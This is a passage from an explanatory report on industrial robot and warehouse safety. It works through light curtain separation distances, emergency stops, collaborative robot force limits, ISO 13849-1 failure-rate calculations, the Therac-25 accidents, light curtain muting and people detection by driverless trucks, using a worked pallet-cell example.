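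A gate at the pallet opening would have to open for every truck, so the cell has a light curtain there instead. The curtain must let pallets through while still detecting people, which requires muting, a carefully controlled suspension of the curtain's protective function. Another option is a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across an area just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. It can detect someone standing inside the cell as well as someone crossing the boundary, but a single scanner cannot detect a person hidden behind a full pallet.

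Newer sensors monitor a volume of space instead of a flat area. DGUV states that the same walking speed applies to them, but that lidar systems, which measure distance with laser light, can need extra distance depending on the application.

None of these safeguards helps a person who has to stand beside a moving arm to teach it a new stacking pattern. That person switches the robot to manual mode and holds a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the switch is in its middle position, and stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for teaching. If the arm takes half a second to stop, it travels at most 125 millimetres, compared with up to 750 at 1,500 millimetres per second. The 2025 standard also allows a faster manual mode, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it is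 only for checking a program, and the person must still hold the switch.

### How far away the light curtain must be

A light curtain does not physically stop anyone, so it protects people only if the arm comes to rest before they get there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

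- **S**, the separation distance, is the shortest distance allowed between the curtain and the danger.
- **K** is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches.
- **T**, the overall system response time, runs from the moment someone breaks a beam until the danger has ended, which here means that the arm has stopped.
- **DDS**, the reaching distance, is how far part of the body can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts.
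- **Z** is an allowance for things such as measurement error or weakening brakes.

Older manuals call S the "minimum distance", T the "overall system stopping performance" and DDS the "intrusion distance". ISO has deprecated all three terms.

Suppose that the pallet cell has a total response time of 0.5 seconds, and that the curtain has a resolution of 30 millimetres, meaning that it detects anything at least that thick. The usual reaching distance for a curtain this fine is eight times the resolution minus 14 millimetres, or 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. Leaving Z at zero for now, the first calculation uses the speed of a hand, 2,000 millimetres per second:

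S = (2,000 × 0.5) + 128 = 1,128 mm

Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the integrator may recalculate with the walking speed, as long as the final distance is at least 500:

S = (1,600 × 0.5) + 128 = 928 mm

The lower speed is reasonable because someone that far away cannot reach in without moving their whole body. Even at this speed, an extra delay of only 0.2 seconds, perhaps from a slow network or a heavier box, adds 1,600 × 0.2 = 320 millimetres, so the curtain would have to be 1,248 millimetres away.

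The integrator has to measure this distance from the furthest point that the arm and its box can reach towards the opening. The pallet arm reaches three metres even without a box, so the curtain would be about four metres from the arm's base. If the calculated distance does not fit, ISO requires a change to the design, so the integrator cannot simply move the curtain closer. The integrator could restrict the arm's movement near the opening, make it stop faster or choose another safeguard.

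The response time should come from the worst case, with the arm at full speed, fully extended and carrying its heaviest box. Pilz says that when engineers measure it, they take the highest of ten results. Robot makers can provide some of the data. Hartmann and colleagues report that makers must measure stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100% of speed, load and extension, unless the robot has a safety function that limits them.

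The figure of 928 millimetres also holds only if nobody can get further past the curtain by another route. According to an interview in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the previous edition did not account for people reaching under the lowest beam, which could be up to 300 millimetres above the floor. A curtain placed correctly under the old edition may be too close under the new one.

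The approach speeds apply only to people aged 14 and over, and the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. A person running at three metres per second would cover the 928 millimetres in about 0.3 seconds, before the arm stopped. If workers sometimes run through the opening to get past a truck, the integrator cannot rely on this calculation and needs to change the layout.

### Why the emergency stop is only a back-up

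An emergency stop starts with what ISO 13850 calls a single human action. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice the danger, be close to a button and be free to press it. In Michigan the trapped operator could not free himself, and nobody else noticed for at least ten minutes. Even an alert colleague might need a second to react, during which a person walks 1.6 metres.

The first edition of the standard (ISO, 1996) did not allow designers to substitute the emergency stop for safeguards, and described it as a back-up for cases such as a failure. The later edition still treats it as complementary to other measures (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO 13850:2015*). A pallet opening is therefore unprotected if the risk assessment relies on an emergency button to protect people there.

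The emergency stop button is still useful, for example when a box starts to slip and no sensor detects it. ABB sets its robots to a category 0 emergency stop by default, although it prefers category 1. After a stop, someone has to reset the button and then switch the motors on separately. ABB's emergency stop keeps power on in the circuits for manual brake release, which could help rescuers free a trapped person. They would first need to support the arm, because releasing its brakes could let it fall.

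*E-Stop*, a page from the safety-sensor maker Leuze, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from an emergency switch-off, which cuts the energy. People who do electrical work should not treat a pressed stop button as proof that the power is off, because there may still be voltage in the drive after an emergency stop.

### Letting people and robots share a space

In a collaborative application, a person and a robot working automatically share a guarded space for at least part of the job. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, first set out how to do this safely, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes most of it. Safety depends on the whole application, since even a gentle arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for this reason.

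The simplest arrangement is monitored standstill. The robot makes a category 2 stop when a person enters, and the controller checks that it stays still. OSHA says the robot may restart without a manual reset only if sensors confirm that everyone has left. This is an exception to the rule on restarting, and it makes the sensors as important as the gate was. Hamrikova and colleagues note that the 2025 edition treats monitored standstill as an ordinary safety function and recognises three ways of collaborating: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

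With hand guiding, the robot moves only while a person holds down a control and steers it. In OSHA's example, a worker guides a robot as it lifts a heavy box and puts it on a truck.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a distance between a person and a moving robot. Sensors track the person, and the robot slows down, changes direction or stops before the gap becomes too small. Hartmann and colleagues report that the binding formula for robots is now in an annex of ISO 10218-2 and takes account of reaction times and the speed of the person. ISO 13855 has a similar formula for any moving machine, which Pilz gives as:

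S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

The new term, SM, is how far the danger moves while the machine is stopping. If the arm is already at its top speed, SM = (v₀ × T) − (d ÷ 2 × tₘ²), where v₀ is its speed, d its deceleration and tₘ the time it spends braking. If the arm moves towards a person at 1,500 millimetres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds, its deceleration is 5,000 millimetres per second squared and it travels 750 − 225 = 525 millimetres. The person walks 800 millimetres in the same half second, so the two must be at least 1,325 millimetres apart when the stop begins, before adding DDS and Z.

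At 250 millimetres per second, with the same reaction time and deceleration, the arm stops in a quarter of a second. The required distance falls to about 456 millimetres, most of which the person covers by walking. Slowing the robot as someone approaches therefore lets them come much closer, but the reduction in distance is smaller if the sensors or the controller are slow.

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, provided that the contact does not hurt them. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for transient contact, in which the robot bumps a part of the body that is free to move away, and quasi-static contact, in which it traps that part against something solid. For the hand, the limits are 280 newtons in transient contact and 140 in quasi-static contact. There are separate limits on pressure because a sharp corner concentrates the force. The limits cover 29 areas of the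 body and, according to OSHA, aim to avoid pain. The integrator has to prevent contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat.

To check that a robot stays within the limits, a technician places a measuring device where the robot could hit or trap someone, and runs the robot into it under the worst conditions the task allows. The device has a spring and a soft layer that imitate the stiffness of the body part. The technician then compares the measured force and pressure with the limits for that part. Hartmann and colleagues expect this testing to raise costs enough to discourage some collaborative applications, and suggest that simulation could reduce the number of physical tests.

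Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers at DLR drove a lightweight arm with tools such as a screwdriver or a knife into soft materials, including lamb tissue and artificial skin. The tools went deep into the tissue without collision detection, but when the arm detected force and stopped automatically, the forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries. DLR still concluded that robots working with people should not carry sharp tools, so it evidently did not consider detection sufficient on its own. Hamrikova and colleagues give no forces or depths, so readers cannot tell from their account how much margin the stop left.

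Force limiting also failed to protect a seven-year-old boy at a chess tournament in Moscow, where a Universal Robots arm broke his finger. The supplier said the robot had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues blame a poor risk assessment, a rigid gripper and a lack of sensors to detect people. A robot that stops on contact may still keep hold of what it has trapped, which is one reason to measure squeezing separately from impact.

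Force limiting is a poor choice for the pallet arm. A 25-kilogram box weighs about 245 newtons, so an arm that can lift it can also push with more than the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand. The box itself could also crush someone. The 2025 standard sets less strict requirements for a class of small robots, but Hartmann and colleagues give the limits for that class as 50 newtons of force, 10 kilograms of moving arm and 250 millimetres per second, and the pallet arm exceeds the force limit. They think separation monitoring or ordinary fences will often remain the better choice for fast work. Of the two, the fence is simpler for this cell.

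### When stopping gets worse

A stop that works every day can still become too slow. The table lists some ways a stop in the pallet cell can become too slow or fail outright.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the stop | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Joint brakes wear | The arm travels further after a power cut | Longer stopping time in a test |
| Someone raises the speed or the box weight | The arm needs longer to slow down | A test at the new speed and weight, or a changed setting |
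| A new device or network adds a delay | The arm starts braking later | Longer total time, although the brakes are sound |
| One contactor welds shut | Only the other contactor can cut the power | The two channels disagree and the controller refuses a restart |
| The vacuum valve leaks | The arm stops but drops its box | A test with the pump switched off and a box in the gripper |

The controller can detect the welded contactor by itself, but someone has to check for most of the other problems. Pressing a button and watching the arm stop is not enough, because nobody can reliably judge a difference of 0.2 seconds by eye. OSHA advises employers to check periodically how well the robot stops and whether the safety distances are still correct.

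The integrator can make this check much easier by placing the curtain farther back to allow for wear and writing down the longest acceptable response time. If the curtain is 1,088 millimetres from the danger instead of 928, the extra 160 millimetres allow for another tenth of a second. The maintenance team then knows that if the measured response time exceeds 0.6 seconds, the arm must stay off until someone has repaired it or moved the curtain.

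## Calculating whether a safety function is reliable enough

A stopping test shows only that the pallet arm stops on the day of the test. The gate's required performance level (PL) of e limits how often the arm can keep its power after someone opens the gate. Such failures are too rare to count by watching one gate, so engineers calculate the rate from data on the parts.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, reports that 90% of 715 machine makers and users surveyed in 2012 and 2013 used ISO 13849-1. IEC 62061 does the same job but grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). It is the machinery version of IEC 61508, a general standard that also covers chemical plants and other industries. ISO and IEC tried to merge the two methods but gave up in 2015.

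Both methods produce a PFHD, the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens the abbreviation to PFH and calls the value a frequency. DGUV says this makes no technical difference.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | More than 1.1 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | More than 11 years | 1 |
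| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | More than 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | More than 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,142 years | 3 |

The figures in years apply to a large number of installations running round the clock. For example, a thousand gates that only just reached PL e would have nearly one dangerous failure a year in total. IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4 for even lower rates, but HSE states that nobody may claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

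### Choosing a structure

The engineer first splits the gate function into the gate switch, the safety PLC and the contactors, and adds up their failure rates, because the function needs all three to work. The maker of the safety PLC states its failure rate, but the integrator has to work out the rates for the switch and the contactors, starting with the structure, which ISO 13849-1 calls the category.

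| Category | Structure | What one fault can do | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Disable the function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | Disable the function, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | Stay hidden in some cases, while the function still works | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough monitoring | Stop the machine from restarting, while the function still works | e |

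Category 2 would be awkward for this gate even if PL d were enough. It normally requires tests to run 100 times as often as people use the safety function, so a gate opened six times an hour would need a test every six seconds. A contactor can be fully tested only by opening it, which stops the arm. The pallet cell instead has two monitored channels, which follow Category 4.

### How long a contactor lasts

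Contactors wear out from switching, so manufacturers rate them in cycles. The rating, B10D, is the number of cycles after which 10% of the contactors have failed dangerously, which here means failing to open. A contactor that fails to close only halts production. If the manufacturer's figure covers all failures, engineers often assume that half of them are dangerous.

Six openings an hour, 16 hours a day and 300 days a year make 28,800 cycles. For a contactor with a B10D of 1.3 million, the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is:

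MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × cycles per year) = 1,300,000 ÷ 2,880 ≈ 451 years

The factor of 0.1 is there because, at a constant failure rate, about a tenth of the parts fail in the first tenth of the mean time to failure.

A mean time to dangerous failure of 451 years means that about one in 451 contactors fails dangerously each year while in service, not that any contactor will last that long. The method assumes a service life of 20 years. Ten percent of these contactors would have failed dangerously after 45 years, so they can stay in service for the full 20. If they switched 60 times an hour, the mean would fall to 45 years and they would need to be replaced after four and a half.

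ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD of each channel at 100 years, or at 2,500 years in Category 4, so that good parts cannot make up for a weak structure. Without the cap, a single contactor with an MTTFD of 451 years would have a failure rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the band for PL d. With the cap, the engineer has to use 100 years, which raises the rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and limits the contactor to PL c. In Category 4, the engineer can use the full 451 years.

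### What a second contactor adds

Over 20 years, each contactor has about a 4.3% chance of failing dangerously. If the two failed independently and nobody checked them, the chance that both had failed by the end would be about 0.19%, or one in 530.

Monitoring removes most of that risk. The safety PLC reads an extra contact that is mechanically linked to the main ones, so it detects a welded contactor the next time the gate opens. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect. ISO 13849-1 uses four values for it (0, 60, 90 and 99%), and this check can be rated at 99%.

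The 99% diagnostic coverage depends on how often people open the gate. DGUV notes that the check may be credited with 99% if it happens at least once a month, but with nothing if it happens less than once a year. A rarely opened maintenance hatch may therefore need a scheduled test. Wiring the switches of several gates in series can also hide faults. If one switch sticks, the controller detects that its two channels disagree, but opening and closing another gate makes them agree again and can clear the warning. Hauke and colleagues say that engineers have to assume a lower diagnostic coverage in such cases.

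Monitoring protects much less against common-cause failures, such as a power surge welding both contactors at once. ISO 13849-1 addresses these with a checklist. The last column shows how the pallet cell might score.

| Measure | Points available | Pallet cell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wiring for the two channels | 15 | 15 |
| Different technology or design in each channel | 20 | 0 |
| Protection against overload | 15 | 15 |
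| Well-tried components | 5 | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common causes during design | 5 | 5 |
| Training for designers and maintainers | 5 | 0 |
| Protection against dirt or electrical interference | 25 | 25 |
| Protection against heat, damp, vibration and the like | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** |

The pass mark is 65, and a partly implemented measure gets no points. If an electrician ran both channels through one cable, the cell would lose 15 points and fail.

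A pass lets the engineer assume that no more than 2% of a channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel. Hauke and colleagues point out that at 10% a second channel would be almost useless. For these contactors, 2% means a chance of about 1 in 1,100 over 20 years that a single event disables both, or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. This is nearly all the risk that remains once the monitoring works.

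### Adding up the gate

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), cites the company's reference calculation for an emergency stop, which has the same structure as the gate's. The last column of the table is a rough estimate for the pallet gate, using the same safety PLC, the contactors above, and a gate switch rated at 20 million cycles. That switch would have an MTTFD of 6,944 years, which the cap reduces to 2,500.

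| Dangerous failures per hour | Siemens stop, ISO 13849-1 | Siemens stop, IEC 62061 | Pallet gate, ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (button or gate switch) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (safety PLC) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| **Total** | **7.35 × 10⁻⁹** | **1.24 × 10⁻⁸** | **1.1 × 10⁻⁸** |

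The gate's calculated failure rate is one dangerous failure in about 10,400 years, roughly a ninth of the maximum rate PL e allows. In practice, engineers use software such as the German institute's free program SISTEMA, which would give a slightly different figure.

The two methods give results that differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors. Most of the difference probably comes from the assumption about common-cause failures, because the IEC calculation used 10% and the ISO method builds in 2%. Both results are well within the top grade, so the difference doesn't affect the grade here, but it shows that the second digit of such a result means little.

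A humanoid robot cannot rely on contactors to stop it safely, because it needs power to stay upright. It depends on balancing software instead, and nobody has established how often that software fails, so Ding and colleagues could not fill in the reaction row of the same calculation. They interrupted the robot's communications 12 times, and it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds each time, but 12 successes are far too few to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

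### Failures that the rate leaves out

The calculation covers random hardware failures, in which a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. It does not cover systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or procedures and recur whenever the same conditions arise. The rule that a closed gate means an empty cell is one such mistake, and more reliable contactors will not correct it.

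Redundancy may not help either, since two controllers running the same wrong program will produce the same error. In a hardware example from Hauke and colleagues, a designer uses two ordinary PLCs for safety, and a surge in their shared power supply disables both. HSE therefore recommends reliable parts, redundancy and testing to protect against random failure. To protect against systematic failure, it recommends using different technologies and managing the whole project carefully, from the hazard analysis to later modifications. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now expressly requires a management plan that sets out who is responsible for each activity and how they will do it.

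All software failures are systematic, because software does not wear out. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. A well-written safety program of 2,000 lines might contain four to six errors, and nobody could predict whether any of them would keep the arm running when it should stop. ISO 13849-1 therefore gives no failure rate for software. It sets rules for writing it, which become stricter as the performance level (PL) rises.

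The integrator's programmers normally write safety functions in a restricted language, such as diagrams that connect ready-made function blocks, because this makes mistakes less likely. A program in a general language such as C has to meet much more demanding requirements.

They also work in stages: they write a specification, design the program, code it, and then test the modules, the program on its hardware and the finished function. At each stage someone checks the result against that of the previous stage. For simple programs made of validated blocks, the 2023 edition allows a shorter process that goes straight from specification to code.

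Reviewers are more independent at higher performance levels (PLs). At PL c, programmers may write the specification themselves and have colleagues review it. At PL e, the project manager might write it, and someone outside the programming team, such as the head of hardware, might join the review. For PL d and e, reviewers should also trace how signals move through the program. They might find that an ordinary signal such as "conveyor ready" can override the gate signal.

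A certified safety PLC saves the integrator much of this work because its maker has already had the operating software and function blocks assessed. But Hauke and colleagues warn that certified blocks can still cause dangerous failures if someone connects them wrongly or enters the wrong settings.

All these methods assume that a person can read the program and compare it with a specification. DGUV notes that the software rules contain nothing specific on artificial intelligence.

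### When software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

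The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the target into place. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Part of the software did not register the correction, and the patient received the strong beam with no target in the way. The same thing happened to another patient there a few weeks later.

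AECL's older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its separate hardware interlocks kept the beam off, so users noticed only blown fuses. AECL left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, which one programmer had written with little documentation.

A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program could hold numbers only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable.

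AECL's 1983 safety calculation left out programming errors and gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without explaining where this number came from. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses in Texas and the last one, in Washington, happened after this claim. AECL eventually added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

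The accidents are a good reason to keep the gate circuit separate from the computer that plans the arm's movements, so that an error in that computer cannot hold the contactors closed. Safety functions can still use software, as the pallet cell's safety PLC does.

### What changed for robot makers

Robot makers do similar calculations for the safety functions inside the arm's controller. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 spells out many requirements that were previously only implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

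Hartmann and colleagues describe a new binding annex that lists each safety function, the event that triggers it and the result it must achieve. The new functions include limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The maker also has to document each function's PL or SIL, failure rate, diagnostic coverage and response time, which integrators need for their own calculations.

The 2011 edition required PL d for the safety functions of every robot. The new edition keeps PL d for Class II, which includes the pallet arm, but requires only PL b for Class I, the small, slow and weak robots. PL b allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures. Hartmann and colleagues expect this change to make small robots cheaper. The lower requirement is reasonable for a Class I arm without a tool, which can do little harm, but the integrator cannot assume that PL b is enough once the arm carries a tool.

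The new edition also protects safety settings, such as the speed limit or the boundary of the area where the arm may move. The controller calculates a checksum, a short code derived from all the settings, which changes if anyone alters one. The integrator can record the checksum when the cell is finished, and a technician can later compare it with the current one. A matching checksum shows that the settings have not changed, but they may have been wrong from the start.

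### How far to trust the number

Numerical targets have advantages. The predecessor of ISO 13849-1 graded circuits only by their structure, so a two-channel circuit could get the same grade with poor parts as with good ones. A failure rate lets the integrator combine parts from different suppliers and see where improvement is worthwhile. In the pallet gate, the switch contributes less than a tenth of the total failure rate, so a more expensive switch would waste money.

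One objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. The method assumes a constant failure rate, which does not describe worn contactors well, and replacing them on time only partly solves this. ISO's 2026 technical report on the mathematical models behind the rates makes the same assumption. Rounding can also produce perverse results. Hauke and colleagues note that replacing an unreliable but well-monitored part with a more reliable one can make the calculated result worse, because the change lowers the average diagnostic coverage.

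These are minor problems, since the method mostly errs on the safe side. A much more important limitation is that the rate covers only the circuit, not the people around it. HSE suggests that an operator in a well-designed process plant typically fails to take the right action one time in ten, and at best one time in 100. Suppose that after one gate opening in 1,000, someone is still inside the pallet cell when a colleague goes to press reset. That would happen about 29 times a year. If the colleague overlooked the person one time in ten, the arm would restart with someone inside about three times a year, compared with one circuit failure in 10,400 years.

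These warehouse odds are invented, but even if they are 100 times too high, the colleague is still by far the greater danger. The integrator should therefore use the failure rate to reject bad circuits. A gate with a failure rate above 10⁻⁷ needs a better design, but one that meets this limit may still need a sensor behind the pallet.

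## Joining machines into a production line or warehouse

The gate's failure rate covers only one circuit. The pallet arm also works with a conveyor and a fleet of trucks, and each may come from a different supplier, with separate evidence that it is safe. No supplier will have checked what happens if a truck drives in while the arm is swinging towards the opening.

Under ISO 11161, the standard for joining machines into a system, the integrator must treat that system as a new machine. The second edition dates from 2007, and ISO has prepared a final draft of a third.

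The integrator has to check whether each supplier's assumptions still hold in the new surroundings. ISO gives the example of a fence that becomes too low because someone has built stairs beside it. In the pallet cell, a stack of empty pallets could have the same effect. A conveyor can also block the side of a neighbouring machine from which that machine's supplier expected people to do repairs.

Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025, the robot standard for integrators, now covers the "robotic application", which includes the goods, the robot's program and the supporting machines. If a warehouse switches from boxes to barrels, the application changes even though the machines stay the same. The standard's list of tasks to assess has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, software integration and disposal.

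Hartmann and colleagues' description of the standard's scope excludes mounting a robot on a driverless truck, but elsewhere they say its new definitions extend to such machines. The trucks in the pallet cell only make deliveries, so ISO 10218-2 covers the arm, ISO 3691-4 covers the trucks, and ISO 11161 covers the connections between them.

### What each gate and button stops

If every gate stopped the whole warehouse, people would soon look for ways to avoid opening one. ISO says in its 2024 draft of the new edition that short stops and quick restarts reduce the motivation to defeat safeguards. The integrator therefore divides the installation into zones so that a person can work in one while the others keep running. The part of the installation that a gate or button controls is called its span of control.

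ISO illustrates this with five machines linked by a conveyor. If the whole line is a single zone, opening any gate stops everything. If the line is split into two zones, opening a gate stops only the machines in that gate's zone, unless the gate is between the zones. Opening that gate has to stop the machines in both, because a person standing there could reach either.

The pallet cell might have these spans of control:

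| Event | Arm and cell conveyor | Truck at the opening | Other trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens | Stop | Stops, or stays out | Keep running |
| Person breaks the light curtain | Stop | Stops | Keep running |
| Someone presses an emergency stop at the cell | Stop | Stops | Keep running |
| Someone presses the emergency stop on a truck in the opening | Stop | Stops | Keep running |

An integrator could easily miss the last row, because the truck's supplier provides its emergency button. If a truck has trapped someone against the edge of the opening, stopping only the truck leaves that person within reach of the arm. ISO requires that after an emergency stop in one zone, no hazard remains at its boundary with the next. All emergency buttons for a zone must also stop the same machines, since nobody has time in an emergency to work out which button stops which machine.

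The integrator also has to consider how a stop affects neighbouring machines. If the main conveyor outside the cell stops and the arm keeps unloading, boxes pile up and fall. The conveyor has to signal when it is full so that the arm pauses. ISO's draft calls this an operational stop, meaning one that serves production only. The arm may start again as soon as there is room on the conveyor, so nobody should rely on this kind of stop to approach it safely.

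When a zone restarts, someone may still be inside, hidden behind a pallet. ISO suggests a two-step reset. Someone presses a button inside the cell, where they can see the hidden area, then leaves and presses a second button outside within a limited time. Another option is a trapped-key system. Each person who enters takes a key, and the arm cannot start until all the keys are back. This protects a person still inside even if a colleague leaves and forgets them, provided that everyone takes a key.

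### Who is responsible for each connection

ISO makes the integrator responsible for the overall safety strategy, including the connections between control systems. The integrator needs the warehouse operator to describe the goods, the shifts and the workers' qualifications, and the suppliers to provide data on their machines. In return, the integrator tells the suppliers about hazards that the layout creates and the operator about the risks that remain. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires the integrator's handbook to give the performance level, inputs, outputs and response time of every safety function.

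It helps to list every signal that passes between machines and put one firm in charge of each. For the pallet cell, part of the list might look like this:

| Signal | Danger if it is wrong | What happens if it is missing | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell to truck: "you may enter" | The truck drives in while someone is inside | The truck waits outside | Integrator |
| Truck to cell: "I have left" | The arm hits the truck or knocks its load over | The arm stays back | Truck supplier |
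| Main conveyor to cell: "there is room" | Boxes pile up and fall | The arm pauses | Conveyor supplier |

Without such a list, the truck supplier may assume that the cell checks for people before letting a truck in, while the integrator assumes that the truck's sensors will detect them.

### Letting a pallet through the light curtain

Pallets trigger a light curtain just as people do, so every delivery would stop the arm without muting, which briefly suspends the curtain. The sensors and logic that control muting are part of the safety function and have to be as reliable as the risk assessment requires. ISO adds that muting must not expose anyone to a hazard, so the arm has to be out of the way before muting starts.

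A delivery could work like this:

1. The truck stops outside and asks to enter.
2. The arm draws back, and the safety PLC checks that it stays there and that the gate is closed.
3. The cell gives permission, and the truck drives in slowly.
4. The pallet breaks two muting beams at almost the same time, and the PLC mutes the curtain.
5. The truck passes through, and the curtain becomes active again.
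6. The truck sets down the pallet and leaves in the same way. The arm starts work only when the cell is empty and the curtain is active.

The two muting beams often cross in an X just inside the curtain. In front of the curtain, the beams are far enough apart that a pallet can block both, while a person normally blocks only one. Someone walking towards the crossing point breaks the curtain first, which stops the arm.

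A time limit prevents the muting from lasting longer than a delivery takes. Suppose the truck and its pallet are 3.2 metres long together and move at 0.3 metres per second. They take about 11 seconds to pass, so the integrator might set a limit of 15 seconds. If the truck breaks down in the opening, the curtain becomes active after 15 seconds, detects the truck and keeps the arm stopped.

Muting can fail in several ways:

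| What happens | What limits the danger |
|---|---|
| Someone follows the truck in | A sensor inside the cell has to confirm that nobody is there before the arm moves |
| Someone squeezes in beside the truck | Hinged flaps with switches fill the gap |
| Someone tapes over one muting sensor, or it sticks | The PLC detects that one sensor has been active for too long without the other |
| Loose plastic film breaks one beam early | Muting does not start, and the curtain stops the arm |

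If the muting function has a fault, ISO requires the control system to block further muting until someone repairs the fault. The plastic film is harmless at first, but if it stops the arm ten times a shift, someone may tape over both sensors.

The side gap is a harder problem because it should be narrow enough to keep people from slipping in beside the truck, but wide enough for a person to stand clear of it. According to *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, trucks may drive at full rated speed where there are more than 500 millimetres of space on each side and their person detection is active. That much space also lets a person walk into the cell. A wide opening with flaps that a trapped person can push aside partly meets both aims. The sensor inside the cell still protects better, because it works however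 the person got in.

### How a driverless truck detects people

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, but not those that only follow rails. It also sets requirements for the area where the trucks drive, because a truck that is safe in a wide aisle may crush someone in a narrow one.

According to TÜV Rheinland's guide, the 2020 edition listed 27 safety functions and required PL d for detecting people and for controlling the brakes. The older European standard only required the detection system to send a signal that enabled the truck to stop. Since 2020, the truck has had to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person, so testers have to assess the sensor and the brakes together.

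Most such trucks use a safety-rated laser scanner, which monitors an area in front of the truck called the protective field. If anything enters the field, the truck brakes. The field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, which depends heavily on speed. For a truck that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second:

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Minimum field length |
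|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.05 m | 0.14 m |

These lengths leave no margin for error or worn brakes. The truck switches to a shorter field as it slows down, which lets it approach a pallet without stopping for it. The switch has to depend on the measured wheel speed rather than the commanded speed, because a truck going faster than commanded could otherwise be using a field that was too short.

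If a truck's detection field is wider than the aisle, the truck detects the shelves and stops, so engineers make the field narrower there. The truck then detects people later when they step out from between the shelves. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 standard does not cover people who step sideways into a truck's path, so a truck can comply with the standard and still hit them. The warehouse operator has to reduce this risk by other means, such as slowing trucks at crossings or putting barriers at the ends of the shelves.

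Loads cause a similar problem. If a pallet sticks out 100 millimetres on each side, the scanner's field has to be at least that much wider on each side. A scanner near the floor also cannot detect a person's head under a raised fork.

*ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that tracks moving objects. Its software projects the vehicle's outline along the planned path, adds a margin, and predicts whether anything will cross that area, given the forklift's speed and braking. The team used both laser sensors and stereo cameras successfully, but judged the laser system safer because it has a wider field of view. When the forklift detects an obstacle in its path, it stops rather than driving around it.

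### The death at the water bottling plant

The laser-guided forklift death in Layne's survey shows how a truck can injure someone even after its sensors have stopped it. The Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work, describes the incident in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). It happened at a water bottling plant in December 2015.

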